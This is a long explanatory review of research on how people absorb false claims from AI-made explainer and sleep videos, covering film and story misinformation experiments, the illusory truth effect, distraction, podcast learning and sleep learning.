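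Viewers' reactions on YouTube are also a poor warning of errors. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer describe a video from the German channel simpleclub that says a car "has got a lot of force", which could encourage the same misconception. By June 2021 it had nearly 600,000 views and about 49 likes for every dislike, and one commenter thanked the channel for explaining the topic much better than their teacher did.

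This is strong evidence that beginners can accept a false explanation from a short, well-made video. It is weaker evidence about long videos in which most claims are true. The physics video was made solely to teach the false theory, which the researchers chose because it appeals to intuition. An invented death toll doesn't appeal to intuition, but it also doesn't contradict anything viewers have seen for themselves. The trainees watched under supervision and expected a test, so they probably paid more attention than most people do at home.

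Viewers can also miss a conflict between a video and something they firmly believe. THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015) describes research in which Muller showed students a correct video about the physics of objects such as a basketball flying through the air. Many of them had wrong ideas about it. Some said they did not need to pay much attention because they already knew how it worked, and they came away more confident in their mistakes. Viewers can presumably also miss the conflict when a narrator's false claim contradicts something they correctly believe, as happens with stories.

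Feeling that one has understood is therefore a poor check. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, note that explainer videos in general tend to make people overestimate how well they understand a topic. Chatbots can do this too. In *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), people with access to a language model rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than their test results could explain.

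### Confident voices

Listeners often have little besides the narrator's delivery to help them judge a claim. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), which examines misinformation in podcasts and other audio, argues that delivery can influence how credible people find a statement. It also cites research showing that speakers slow down and hesitate before more surprising words. A listener could take such a pause as a hint that the speaker is less sure of what comes next, or at least use it as extra time to think.

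A synthetic narrator can also pause, but its pauses do not reflect doubt. The text-to-speech program is given a finished script that usually does not mark which figures the language model was likely to have invented, so it can read out a false death toll in the same calm voice as the date of the Battle of Hastings.

Research on written answers gives some support to the idea that good style hides errors. Deutsch and Oca report that people in the Stack Overflow study often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human ones because they were clear and sounded professional. Suárez and González cite the concern that well-written answers may seem more scientifically accurate than they are, especially to students who know little about the subject. In the 2026 chatbot study, Li and colleagues made the chatbot always express uncertainty. People adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects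 on their learning were mixed.

That last result suggests that confident wording affects what people accept. But none of these studies varied only the narrator's voice, so they can't show how much a confident voice adds to the effect of a confident script.

### Recognising AI without recognising errors

Much of the public advice about AI video covers how to tell that a video is artificial, which is a different skill from noticing its errors. Some viewers of the Chinese moon-god clips believed them despite the AI label. Conversely, a costume historian can spot a sleeve that is wrong for the period without knowing how the image was made.

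People aren't very good at recognising AI voices. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played people 16 voice recordings in a telephone scam scenario. Most listeners took six of the eight AI voices for human and five of the eight human voices for AI. The researchers had added breathing and hesitation to several of the AI clips, so the test may have been harder than judging an ordinary sleep video. But those features are easy to copy, and the mistakes about human voices are stronger evidence that people struggle to tell the difference. Listeners distrusted voices that were "too smooth" or monotonous, which would lead them to suspect many good human narrators.

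Viewers who notice that a video is artificial may trust it slightly less. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), people gave an original video an average credibility rating of 6.18 and a version with synthetic pictures and narration 5.64. The difference was about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, though both ratings were still high. This result is also evidence against the idea that a synthetic voice makes people more gullible.

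But these ratings apply to the message as a whole. To catch an error, a viewer has to trust one sentence less than the sentences around it. Someone who trusts the whole video less because of its voice will doubt the fact that Anne Boleyn was beheaded in 1536 as much as an invented remark from her executioner.

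## Do false claims from films and stories stay in memory?

A false claim that viewers don't notice does little lasting harm if they forget it by the next day. No one appears to have tested whether people still remember the errors in an AI-generated educational video a week after watching it. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with Hollywood history films and from two decades of research in which psychologists put errors into short stories.

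### Hollywood history, a week later

In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), Butler, Zaromb and colleagues had undergraduates study short, accurate texts on historical topics and watch clips from feature films about the same topics. They wanted to know which version the students would remember when a film contradicted a text.

One clip came from *The Last Samurai* (2003), a film about the Satsuma Rebellion, a samurai uprising in 1870s Japan. In the clip, American soldiers arrive to prepare the Imperial Army to put down the revolt. The Japanese actually hired French advisers, according to *Historical movies help students learn*, a release from Washington University in St. Louis. The French army was among the most powerful in the world, while the American army was still rebuilding after the Civil War.

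*Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a study in which students read texts and watched five-minute film clips. Each clip included one fact that matched the text and one that contradicted it. The students answered questions about the texts a week later. When film and text agreed, they gave about 50% more correct answers than when they had only read the text (for example, six instead of four). When the film was wrong, they often gave the film's version, sometimes as much as half the time.

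A second experiment, with 54 more students, produced the same pattern. Students who gave the film's version were often confident in it, and some said they had read it in the text.

The researchers also tested warnings. Before each clip, students received no warning, a general reminder that popular films can be inaccurate, or a specific warning about the error they were about to see. According to Education Week (2009), the specific warning told students how the film presents an event and how it really happened. The general reminder made no difference. The specific warning "substantially reduced" the effect, according to the paper's abstract. The release says it "completely negated" the effect, but the abstract's wording is safer.

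According to Scientific American, students who received a specific warning marked the film's version as false in their memories. Such a warning also repeats the correct answer, so it may work partly as extra teaching. Someone must already know the error to write the warning, so it is hard to use on a video that nobody has checked.

History teachers sometimes ask a class to find a film's mistakes as an exercise. Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012), in a follow-up also called *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, tested this in two experiments. Telling people to look for errors did not reduce how many they later repeated. Even people who had spotted an error sometimes gave it as their answer on the test. Participants repeated far fewer errors if the researchers told them afterwards what the film had got wrong.

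Students in these film experiments answered questions about what the texts had said, so their answers measured memory of a text more directly than belief about history. A student who answered "American" may just have confused the film with the text. The students' confidence suggests that many of them believed the answer, but a stricter test of belief would be to ask them what happened in Japan. Experiments with short stories use factual questions of this kind.

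### Errors planted in short stories

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that contained information about the real world. Much of the later research builds on their method. In one story, a man says he hopes to cross the world's largest ocean, which he calls the Pacific, calls the Atlantic or doesn't name, depending on the version. After a short break, readers took a general-knowledge test that included the question "What is the world's largest ocean?"

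*Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (2023) repeated this with 72 students, who read two stories containing 24 such facts. They spent five minutes on a puzzle after each story before taking the test, and they were told to leave a question blank if they didn't know the answer. The table shows how the wording of the story changed their answers.

| What the story stated | Correct answers | Answers giving the planted error |
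|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 30.6% | 4.6% |
| The error | 21.2% | 36.5% |

Reading an error in a story made people about eight times as likely to give it as an answer. Correct answers fell by only about nine percentage points, so most of the new errors replaced blanks or other wrong answers. The stories therefore mainly filled gaps in what people knew.

People can pick up broader false beliefs in the same way. In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) gave 28 students a 19-page story whose characters discussed 16 everyday topics. Half of the claims were false, for example that seat belts do not save lives. In a separate survey, students had picked the correct version of these claims 92% of the time. The readers were told to answer according to everyday life, but they still made twice as many mistakes on topics where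 the story's claim was false as on those where it was true.

Listening to stories may have similar effects to reading them. In *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Balota and Roediger had adults both listen to and read stories, and found that false facts misled healthy older people. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) used spoken stories with children in their first years of school. Only the older children repeated errors on a later test.

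### Why knowing the answer gives so little protection

Errors in stories can mislead even people who already know the correct facts. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) asked people general-knowledge questions, then two weeks later had them read stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, people repeated errors about facts they had previously got right, including some they had been most confident about. Knowing a fact beforehand did not make people less likely to be misled about it.

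Psychologists call this knowledge neglect, which means failing to use what one already knows to reject a false claim. Rapp and colleagues give the example of someone who has learned that the capital of Kentucky is Frankfort but then reads that it is Louisville. The reader forms a new link between Kentucky and Louisville. The older link to Frankfort remains, but it may not come to mind strongly enough during reading to expose the mistake. When later tested on the capital, the reader may recall Louisville from the recent sentence, and that can block the correct answer.

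Knowledge also fails to help because people only roughly check what they read. In *Facts from Fiction*, Houts (2021) describes a well-known demonstration that asks people, "How many of each animal did Moses bring on the ark?" Some reply "two", although the ark was Noah's. In the explanation Houts uses, "ark" brings related ideas to mind, and the reader links them with the words of the question while checking whether everything fits. Moses passes this check because he has so much in common with Noah. Marsh and Yang (2017) make the same point about errors that are "close enough" to the truth.

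Implausible errors have less effect. Houts cites a 2014 study by Hinze and co-authors in which readers accepted plausible errors almost as readily as the truth, but were less likely to repeat implausible ones. This suggests that a story that calls Saturn the largest planet should mislead more people than one that says it is Pluto.

False claims in AI-made explainers can be hard to notice because a language model's errors tend to be plausible. Viewers are less likely to notice a wage that is a third too high than a railway in a town during the plague, and the experiments suggest that they are also more likely to repeat the wrong wage.

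### Getting readers to check

Researchers have tried many ways of making readers more careful, and several failed. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio told students that the stories might contain errors, but the students relied on the stories as much as before. The researchers then tested whether reading took up too much of the students' attention. They wrote some stories at the reading level of an American sixth-grader, aged about 11 or 12, which should have left university students plenty of attention for checking, but the students were just as easily misled.

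Rapp and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Fazio and Marsh found that presenting stories more slowly increased the number of errors people later repeated, presumably because they used the extra time to take in the story rather than question it. If so, the slow narration of a sleep video would not by itself make listeners more critical, even if they stayed awake.

Drawing readers' attention to factual claims in a story also backfired. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) printed some phrases in red so that readers only had to judge the factual claims, not find them. Readers became more likely to repeat the highlighted errors, even when these contradicted well-known facts. The red type apparently made the phrases more memorable without making people assess them. Many short videos highlight each word of the subtitles as the narrator speaks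 it, which could have a similar effect on viewers, though it would also help them remember true claims.

Having to judge whether the text was accurate helped people but did not remove the problem. In the 2006 study, students who pressed a key whenever they noticed an error later repeated fewer errors. Marking each sentence as right or wrong also helped in the 2008 study. In her summary of the 2006 experiments, Dreyer (2013) reports that readers still repeated about 5% of the errors they had flagged.

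An article on the website Brewminate reports that people who checked stories sentence by sentence found about 30% of the errors, although they knew enough to find at least 70%. They missed more than half of the errors they could have caught, even with a reminder at every sentence, which viewers of an ordinary video don't get.

Correcting an error seems to work better than flagging it. When Rapp and colleagues asked readers to correct the inaccuracies in the story, the readers made substantially fewer mistakes afterwards. To correct a claim that Louisville is the capital of Kentucky, a reader has to recall "Frankfort", which makes it easier to recall again later. Spotting errors may also help people remember events. In *Misinformation may improve event recall, study finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Henry Roediger, who also worked on the film study, suggests that noticing a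 false detail can prompt people to recall the true one, which strengthens their memory of it. That experiment used slide shows and 72 undergraduates. Correcting errors only helps people who know the right answer, so it can't do much for a beginner watching a video about medieval wages.

General warnings may have some use. *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* cites a 2020 study by Salovich and Rapp in which errors in stories had less effect on people who had first reflected on how easily inaccurate information might influence them. Thinking about their own susceptibility may prompt people to check more than a notice about the story does, but this is a single result, and other general warnings have failed several times.

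Warnings work better in studies of eyewitness memory, where people see an event and later receive false details about it. Higham and colleagues (2017) note that warnings given after the false details typically limit the influence of those details. In their own experiments, a general warning did not remove the effect, but a specific warning that identified the affected questions did. A witness can try to remember the event and compare it with the later account, whereas someone who learned the capital of Kentucky years ago usually has no memory of a particular event to check a false claim against.

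### Remembering the claim but not its origin

People often remember a claim but forget where they learned it, which psychologists call source confusion. This explains why some students in the film experiment believed that they had read the film's errors in the accurate text. According to the theory described in *Face/Off*, memories don't include a reliable record of their source, so people infer the source and can get it wrong.

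Rapp and colleagues report that readers in the 2003 story experiments sometimes said they had learned a false claim before the study, although it was so plainly wrong that they were unlikely to have seen it elsewhere. A viewer who makes the same mistake about a claim in a video has no reason to check it, because it now seems like general knowledge.

Source confusion could also make an error more persuasive over time. *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* cites a 2007 study by Appel and Richter in which false claims from a story had become more persuasive two weeks later. People may have forgotten that the claims came from fiction before they forgot the claims themselves. The same could happen to a viewer who doubts a video at first but later remembers only what the narrator said.

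Forgetting the source explains only part of this. In Fazio and Marsh's study of children, the older children remembered better than the younger ones where they had heard something, yet they repeated more errors. Adults in the 2003 experiments could often trace a fact to the story and still believed they had known it beforehand. *Memory of Fictional Information* adds that one source can contain both fact and invention, as an educational picture book does. Remembering the source therefore doesn't settle whether a claim is true. This applies to most AI-made explainers, since the same video may give the correct year of Anne Boleyn's death and an invented remark from her executioner.

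People's confidence in a memory is also a poor indicator of its accuracy. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* cites eyewitness studies in which people reported false details as confidently as true ones.

### Does an unreliable narrator help?

Since 2020, researchers have reproduced the basic finding and asked whether it depends on who tells the story. In the second experiment of *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*, 52 students read a story told by a woman called Wanda. In one version she was intelligent and well-informed and had an excellent memory. In the other she was absent-minded and tended to leave out or invent details. Students repeated 53% of the credible Wanda's errors and 39% of the absent-minded Wanda's.

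A third experiment, with 105 students, used a quick true-or-false test. Students accepted 71% of the false statements that came from the credible narrator and 58% of those from the other narrator. They accepted 42% of false statements that had not appeared in the story, although these concerned different facts. The narrator's credibility did not affect how well people learned true facts in any of the three experiments.

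A bad reputation reduced the errors people learned, but by surprisingly little given how much the story emphasised it. A full page introduced Wanda, and she kept mentioning her poor memory. Most AI narrators sound more like the first Wanda, and they rarely give listeners this much reason for doubt.

Houts tested whether readers would work out that a narrator was unreliable. Some stories began with two absurd errors, for example that the Pilgrims' ship was called the *Titanic*, while others began with two true statements. A later sentence contained a true fact, a plausible error or an implausible one. The absurd errors gave readers no clear protection against later errors, although Houts had expected them to make readers warier. The only clear effect of the opening errors was that readers learned less from later true facts.

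If this carries over to video, a viewer who notices an obvious early mistake, such as a railway in a medieval town, might trust the correct dates less and still absorb the wrong wage. The result fits poorly with Orticio's finding that young children checked more after noticing false information. But those children could look for more evidence before deciding, whereas Houts's readers went on with the story. Readers may also have taken the *Titanic* as a joke or a sign of the character's ignorance, which is less likely in a programme presented as history.

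### From fiction to AI-made explainers

An AI-made explainer is presented as true, unlike fiction, so people have less reason to doubt it. The Wanda experiments also suggest that people will learn more errors from a source they consider knowledgeable. The difference between explainers and fiction may be smaller than expected, because readers seem to do little checking even of fiction. *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* cites a 1999 study by Strange and Leung in which a story was equally persuasive whether it was labelled news or fiction. The story experiments may therefore be a reasonable guide to factual programmes, and they are unlikely to exaggerate the danger merely because they used fiction.

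*Learning misinformation from fictional sources* describes two opposing effects that a story, unlike a list of facts, might have. Readers absorbed in a story may be less able to draw on what they already know, and so miss more errors. But they may also concentrate on the people and events and forget side details, including the false ones. The balance of these effects could differ between a first-person clip from Pompeii, which resembles a story, and a video about how enzymes work, which does not.

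The errors also differ. Films often get a central event wrong. In *Tombstone*, another film in Butler and colleagues' study, Doc Holliday shoots Johnny Ringo, whose death was officially ruled a suicide. A false claim in a long AI-made video is more often a small detail, such as a thatcher's wage or an abbot's name. Viewers are probably less likely to notice or remember such an error.

The tests reveal errors that might never come up in daily life. A student who reads that the Atlantic is the largest ocean answers a question about it minutes later, and the question helps the student recall the false sentence. Few people who hear a false figure for a medieval thatcher's wages will ever have to recall it. The figure could still influence their idea of how poor medieval workers were, but these experiments did not measure that.

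Viewers of explainers also seldom read an accurate text on the same subject. The students in the film experiment did, and many still gave the film's answer. Without such a text, viewers who know nothing about the subject have no correct answer to remember, which could make them more likely to recall the false one. But reading the text also gave the students a second encounter with the topic, which may have helped them remember the clip. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

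The length of a video matters too. The students in Butler and colleagues' study watched five-minute clips. Each clip contained one error by the film-makers that contradicted the text, and the test asked about that error. A three-hour video contains far more than anyone can remember. The earlier example had 1,350 claims, 27 of them false. Suppose that a week later a viewer remembers one claim in a hundred, and remembers true and false claims equally well. This viewer would remember about 13 true claims and, on average, 0.27 false ones. One person would benefit on balance, but a million such viewers would have about 270,000 false memories between them. The one-in-a-hundred rate is only a guess, and people who are doing something else or falling asleep may remember less.

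Most of the evidence concerns words, or words and moving pictures together, so it does not show what people learn when the narration is correct but the picture is wrong, for example when it shows potatoes in a medieval bowl. *When illustrations mislead*, a study of science texts, notes that researchers know relatively little about how illustrations of a false mechanism affect learning.

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's false physics video is closer in form to an AI-made explainer, since it was presented as teaching and viewers read no correct text alongside it. It changed what viewers believed, but the experiment did not follow them for a week as the film study did. Researchers could fairly easily combine the two designs by making two versions of a long history video that differ only in a few dozen minor facts, showing each version to half of a group, and asking everyone about those facts a week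 later.

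## Does half-attentive listening make people more misinformed?

The students in the film and story experiments had little to do except watch or read. People who put on a six-hour history video are often cooking, answering messages or trying to fall asleep. Half-attentive listening could leave them with more or fewer false beliefs than close attention would.

Half-attentive listening might make people more misinformed because distracted people check claims less. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes a common theory that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic and the other slow and deliberate, and that they accept misinformation more readily when they rely on the fast one. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* cites research suggesting that people judge truth less accurately when they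 divide their attention on social media. Someone who listens while cooking has little deliberate thought left for checking a claim such as that a thatcher earned fourpence a day.

Half-attentive listeners might end up with fewer false beliefs, because distracted people also learn less. Someone who is cooking while a narration plays won't come to believe a wrong figure for a thatcher's wage if they never take it in.

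Both arguments can be right, because they concern different steps. A false claim misleads someone only if they take it in and then fail to reject it. Distraction probably makes people less likely to take in the claim, but also less likely to reject it if they do. Whether distraction makes them more misinformed depends on which effect is larger.

### Why a claim seems truer the second time

A claim can influence people who never decide to believe it. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes the 1977 experiment in which Hasher and co-authors first reported it. People judged plausible statements in three sessions. Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as the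 claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). Half of the statements appeared again in later sessions, and people rated these as truer each time, whether or not they were true.

In most later experiments, people read or hear a list of statements, then minutes or weeks later rate the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. The size of the effect is the difference between their average ratings of the old and new statements.

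Repeated sentences are usually thought to seem truer because they are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. This habit is often sensible, because ease and truth tend to go together in everyday life. Hassan and Barber cite studies that produced a similar effect without repetition, by printing statements in a more readable font or having someone speak them more clearly. A synthetic narrator with very clear diction may therefore seem a little more credible even on a first hearing.

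A newer explanation, the referential theory, is based on how ideas connect in memory. Hearing the sentence about lithium links the metal with lightness. On a second hearing the link already exists, so the parts of the sentence seem to fit together. This can happen even with nonsense such as "A ma is bigger than an omp". The two explanations are compatible, since stronger links may make a repeated sentence easier to process. But the referential theory gives a clearer reason to expect distraction to weaken the effect, because a listener has to follow what a sentence means to form the links.

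Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, then asked how true they were a week later. In the first experiment, 51 people gave statements they had seen before an average of 4.49 on a six-point scale, and new ones 3.76. Ratings kept rising with more repetitions, but by smaller amounts, and the largest increase came when people saw a statement for the second time.

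Viewers of AI-made explainers can easily meet the same claim more than once, since channels copy one another and often draw on the same web myths. Repeating a claim within a single programme may do less to make people believe it. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which one sentence about microcredit appeared up to seven times in a newspaper interview. Some readers saw the repetition as an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief. Someone who hears in three different videos that Vikings wore horned helmets has less reason to suspect such an attempt.

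### Listeners who never ask whether a claim is true

The largest review of the effect is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, in which Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found a fairly small average effect (g = 0.37) after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. On Hassan and Barber's six-point scale, it would be about a quarter of a point.

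The effect depended heavily on what people did when they first met a statement.

| Task at first exposure | Effect size g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Passive processing, such as just reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| A task unrelated to truth, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Judging whether the statement was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |

Few people who play a history video at bedtime consider whether each sentence is true. In that respect they resemble the people in the first two rows of the table. The effect was more than four times as large for those people as for people who judged truth. These averages come from different sets of studies, but the difference remained when Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies.

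None of the rows measures distraction, however. Participants who rated how interesting a sentence was had to pay attention to it, and even the passive participants had a list of statements in front of them and little else to do. The results show what happens when people take in a claim without questioning it, but not how often someone listening while cooking takes in a claim at all.

The average effect was not significantly different for spoken statements (0.30) and written ones (0.38). There were far fewer results for speech, so the true average for spoken statements could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.12 to 0.48. The effect still averaged 0.25 when more than a week passed between the two encounters.

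In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) showed that what people do when they first read a claim affects whether repetition makes it seem truer. In one experiment, 527 adults read claims about invented products, many of them under a bright red "Advertising" label. About a minute later, they rated the claims they had read as truer than new ones, and the label made no significant difference. In a second experiment, people judged the truth of each claim when they first saw it, and the effect disappeared. This protection may not last, since Ye and colleagues cite research in which it wore off after about two days.

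A higher truth rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone has come to believe a claim, because the sentence may only feel familiar. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) tested whether people also accept what a false claim implies. It used false statements about history, such as that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903. This implies that the race continued through both world wars, which it did not.

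In one of their experiments, 286 people rated how interesting such claims were, knowing that some would be false. Afterwards they gave higher truth ratings to false statements that followed from what they had read, and lower ones to true statements that conflicted with it. One of the false claims was that no American astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, which conflicts with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Familiarity can't easily explain why people would doubt a true statement they had never seen before, so the false claims seem to have changed what they believed.

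The effects were small, and even smaller when Mikell and Powell repeated the experiment with 475 people and stricter checks. But the results suggest that a false claim about a thatcher's wage could change a listener's idea of how poor medieval workers were, even if the listener never hears it again.

### When a second task competes for attention

In *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024) found that distraction mostly weakened the effect. Before running the experiments, they had recorded the opposite prediction, because they expected distracted people to think less about whether a claim was true.

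Participants read 18 trivia claims on a screen. One group only read them, while others also answered a question about an underlined word in each claim, such as whether it had fewer than three vowels. After ten minutes of reading unrelated passages, everyone rated the truth of 36 claims, half of them new. In the first experiment, with 132 people, the extra task made no significant difference to the effect of repetition on truth ratings.

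In the next two experiments, people did the vowel task during the first reading, during the final rating, both times, or not at all. The table shows how many points higher they rated the old claims than the new ones, on a six-point scale.

| When people did the vowel task | 181 online participants | 162 university participants |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| During the first reading | 0.29 | 0.77 |
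| During the final rating | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Both times | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Distraction during the first reading seems to have weakened the impression the claims left. In the university experiment, people distracted at that stage had not become more suspicious in general, since they rated new claims almost the same as undistracted people did (3.34 and 3.33). But they rated the claims they had already read at 4.09, compared with 4.59 among undistracted people.

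People who did the vowel task only during the final rating also showed a smaller effect, even though they had read the claims without distraction, so poorer learning can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps they had less attention left to notice that a claim felt familiar or easy to read.

People who did better on the vowel task tended to show a larger illusory truth effect (average correlation 0.25). In the first two experiments, high scorers were about as susceptible as people with no second task. Ly and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been more attentive, or better at doing two things at once. A second task may therefore reduce the effect only to the extent that it keeps people from following what they read or hear.

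Counting vowels differs from doing housework while listening. It keeps a person's eyes on the sentence, and participants had three seconds to read each claim before the question appeared. A listener whose mind wanders may miss several sentences in a row, which would leave even less of an impression. But washing dishes needs hardly any language, so it may interfere with listening less than the vowel task interfered with reading. Ly and colleagues suggest that competing words would disrupt understanding more, such as when people listen to podcasts while scrolling through news or social media, but they left testing this to future research.

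### When people have been told what is false

The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990), which tested a disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that people believe an idea as soon as they understand it, and need a further step to reject it.

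Gilbert and colleagues compare Spinoza's model of the mind to a library that tags only its fiction. If nobody has time to tag a new novel, it looks like nonfiction. Interrupting people should therefore make them mistake false ideas for true ones, but not true ideas for false ones.

The researchers gave 35 students statements defining supposed Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were invented, so students couldn't use anything they already knew. After most statements, the screen showed the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible.

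On a later test, the interruption made little difference to how often students correctly identified true statements (55% without it, 58% with it). For false statements, it reduced correct answers from 55% to 35%. Each student was interrupted on only two false statements, so the 35% comes from about 70 answers. In a second experiment, students learned which smiling men were only pretending to be happy. Interruptions reduced correct answers about the false smiles from 65% to 35%, even when students knew in advance that a smile would be false.

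A 1993 study by Gilbert and colleagues used crime reports with the false statements printed in red. Readers who also had to watch for a digit were more influenced by the false statements in their verdicts than those who only read. *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an essay on such experiments, advises people to be more careful with unreliable information when they are doing something else, even if they are only glancing at a newspaper in a supermarket.

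For *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) turned the crime reports into audio, which makes the study more relevant to narration. A man and a woman took turns reading each report, and the 74 students knew which one was giving false information. The false statements made one crime sound more serious and the other less serious. Half of the students also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir* ("to have").

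The false statements influenced both groups. Students judged the first criminal more harshly than the second by 0.48 standard deviations if they were counting verbs and by 0.57 if they were not, so distraction did not increase the influence. Distraction did worsen their memory of both true and false statements. Pantazi and colleagues then repeated the study with text on a screen, much as in the 1993 version, and again found that distraction had no effect on the verdicts. They suggest that students may have become better at multitasking since the 1990s, or that small differences in the materials mattered.

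The students who could concentrate were therefore misled too, although they knew who was lying. Pantazi and colleagues think people may understand that a statement is false when they hear it and later forget that it was. This seems to happen more in a continuous story. When the researchers presented similar statements one at a time, each with its own label, students no longer mistook false statements for true ones more often than they mistook true statements for false ones. Although this compares separate experiments, it gives reason to suspect that studies using lists of trivia understate the influence of a narrated history.

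Not all psychologists accept that people automatically believe what they hear. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, a review of research on disinformation, argues that people can also reject false information spontaneously. If so, a distracted listener who knows some history might still reject a claim that a medieval town had a train.

The findings on labels are less relevant to AI-made explainers than they might seem. In these experiments, distraction could interfere with people's use of a warning they had already received. A narrator gives no such warning, so listeners can reject a false claim only if they recognise it themselves. Beginners seldom do, so distraction can't reduce their scrutiny by much.

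### Podcasts on the treadmill

People can learn a lot from audio while they exercise. *A Multimodal Evaluation of Podcast Learning, Retention, and Electroencephalographically Measured Attention* (2022) describes a trial with 61 medical students and trainee anaesthetists. Each studied three topics, such as the physiology of the liver: one from a podcast while sitting, another from a podcast while using a treadmill, and the third from a textbook.

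For two of the three topics, participants learned more from the podcasts than from the textbook, and four weeks later they had retained about as much. Recordings of their brain activity showed no difference in attention between the three conditions.

This is evidence that people can remember some of what they hear in background audio. But the participants had medical training, were studying medical material, and knew that the researchers would test them. Using a treadmill also takes little thought. The result probably applies better to someone who listens to a history podcast while jogging than to someone who writes emails while a video plays.

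In everyday coursework, however, students who multitasked did worse in exams, according to *Examining Engagement, Note-Taking, and Multitasking in Podcast-Based Learning* (Oslawski-Lopez and Kordsmeier, 2025). The students, at two American universities, could listen to assigned podcasts, read the transcripts or do both. Those who listened were the most likely to multitask and the least likely to take notes. Less motivated students may both multitask more and study less, so multitasking did not necessarily lower their results.

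These studies are easier to reconcile if the type of activity matters. People can follow the words while walking, but not while reading messages. *The relationship between environmental context and attentional engagement in podcast listening experiences* reports that people often listen while doing other things and that their surroundings can distract them or help them concentrate. The setting can also change from minute to minute, so a driver might follow every sentence on an empty road and then miss the next five minutes in traffic.

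Both studies measured how well people learned correct material. Someone who can learn the liver's functions while on a treadmill could presumably learn a false account of them just as well, but neither study tested that.

### What people learn while asleep

Sleep videos often keep playing for hours after the listener falls asleep. The sleeping brain responds to speech. *Word encoding during sleep is suggested by correlations between word-evoked up-states* cites studies in which the brain's response differed between the sleeper's own name and other names, and between sentences that made sense and ones that didn't. But when that paper appeared in 2014, there was no sound evidence that people could learn words while asleep.

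*Learning New Vocabulary Implicitly During Sleep Transfers With Cross-Modal Generalization Into Wakefulness* (Koroma, Elbaz and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 22 sleeping people heard unfamiliar Japanese words along with sounds that suggested their meanings. After waking, the participants could pick out pictures that matched the words, although they did not know they had learned anything.

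Timing seems to matter a great deal. *Episodic long-term memory formation during slow-wave sleep* describes an experiment in which researchers played invented words paired with their translations at chosen moments in deep sleep, when electrical activity in the brain rises and falls in slow waves. Sleepers apparently linked the two words only if a wave peaked about half a second after the words began. A narrator talks continuously, without timing the words to anyone's brain waves. Some words will coincide with a peak by chance, but even a simple historical claim connects several ideas over several seconds.

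Other results suggest that learning during sleep is very limited. In *Formation and suppression of acoustic memories during human sleep*, 20 people got better at detecting noise patterns they had heard during light sleep or REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, but did worse with patterns they had heard during deep sleep. *Sleep on it!*, a review of beliefs about sleep, finds no strong evidence that people can consciously remember new information they heard while asleep. For example, they can't reliably recognise a list of words the next morning.

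A video that runs all night is therefore unlikely to teach a sleeper many facts, true or false. A faint memory might make a claim feel slightly familiar the next time the person hears it, which would be enough for the illusory truth effect. That is speculation, because these experiments tested single words and noises, and nobody asked the sleepers what they believed.

The time before sleep probably matters more. If the 27 false claims in the three-hour script are spread evenly, someone who stays awake for the first 20 minutes hears three of them. People who wake during the night may hear a few more. It is unclear how much a drowsy listener takes in, because the podcast studies tested people who were awake and the sleep studies tested people who were asleep.

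### How many false claims get through

The same script illustrates why this uncertainty matters so much. Suppose a listener stays awake for all three hours and notices 15% of the 27 false claims, roughly the rate at which learners reported a chatbot's errors in the statistics study. That leaves about 23 unnoticed. The listener would take in about one false claim at a rate of 5%, and about 11 at a rate of 50%.

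Here, a listener takes in a claim if it registers well enough to influence a later judgement. Listeners would recall far fewer claims unprompted a week later.

Changing the share that listeners notice makes much less difference.

| Share of claims taken in | False claims that get through if the listener notices 15% | If the listener notices none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 5.4 |
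| 50% | 11.5 | 13.5 |

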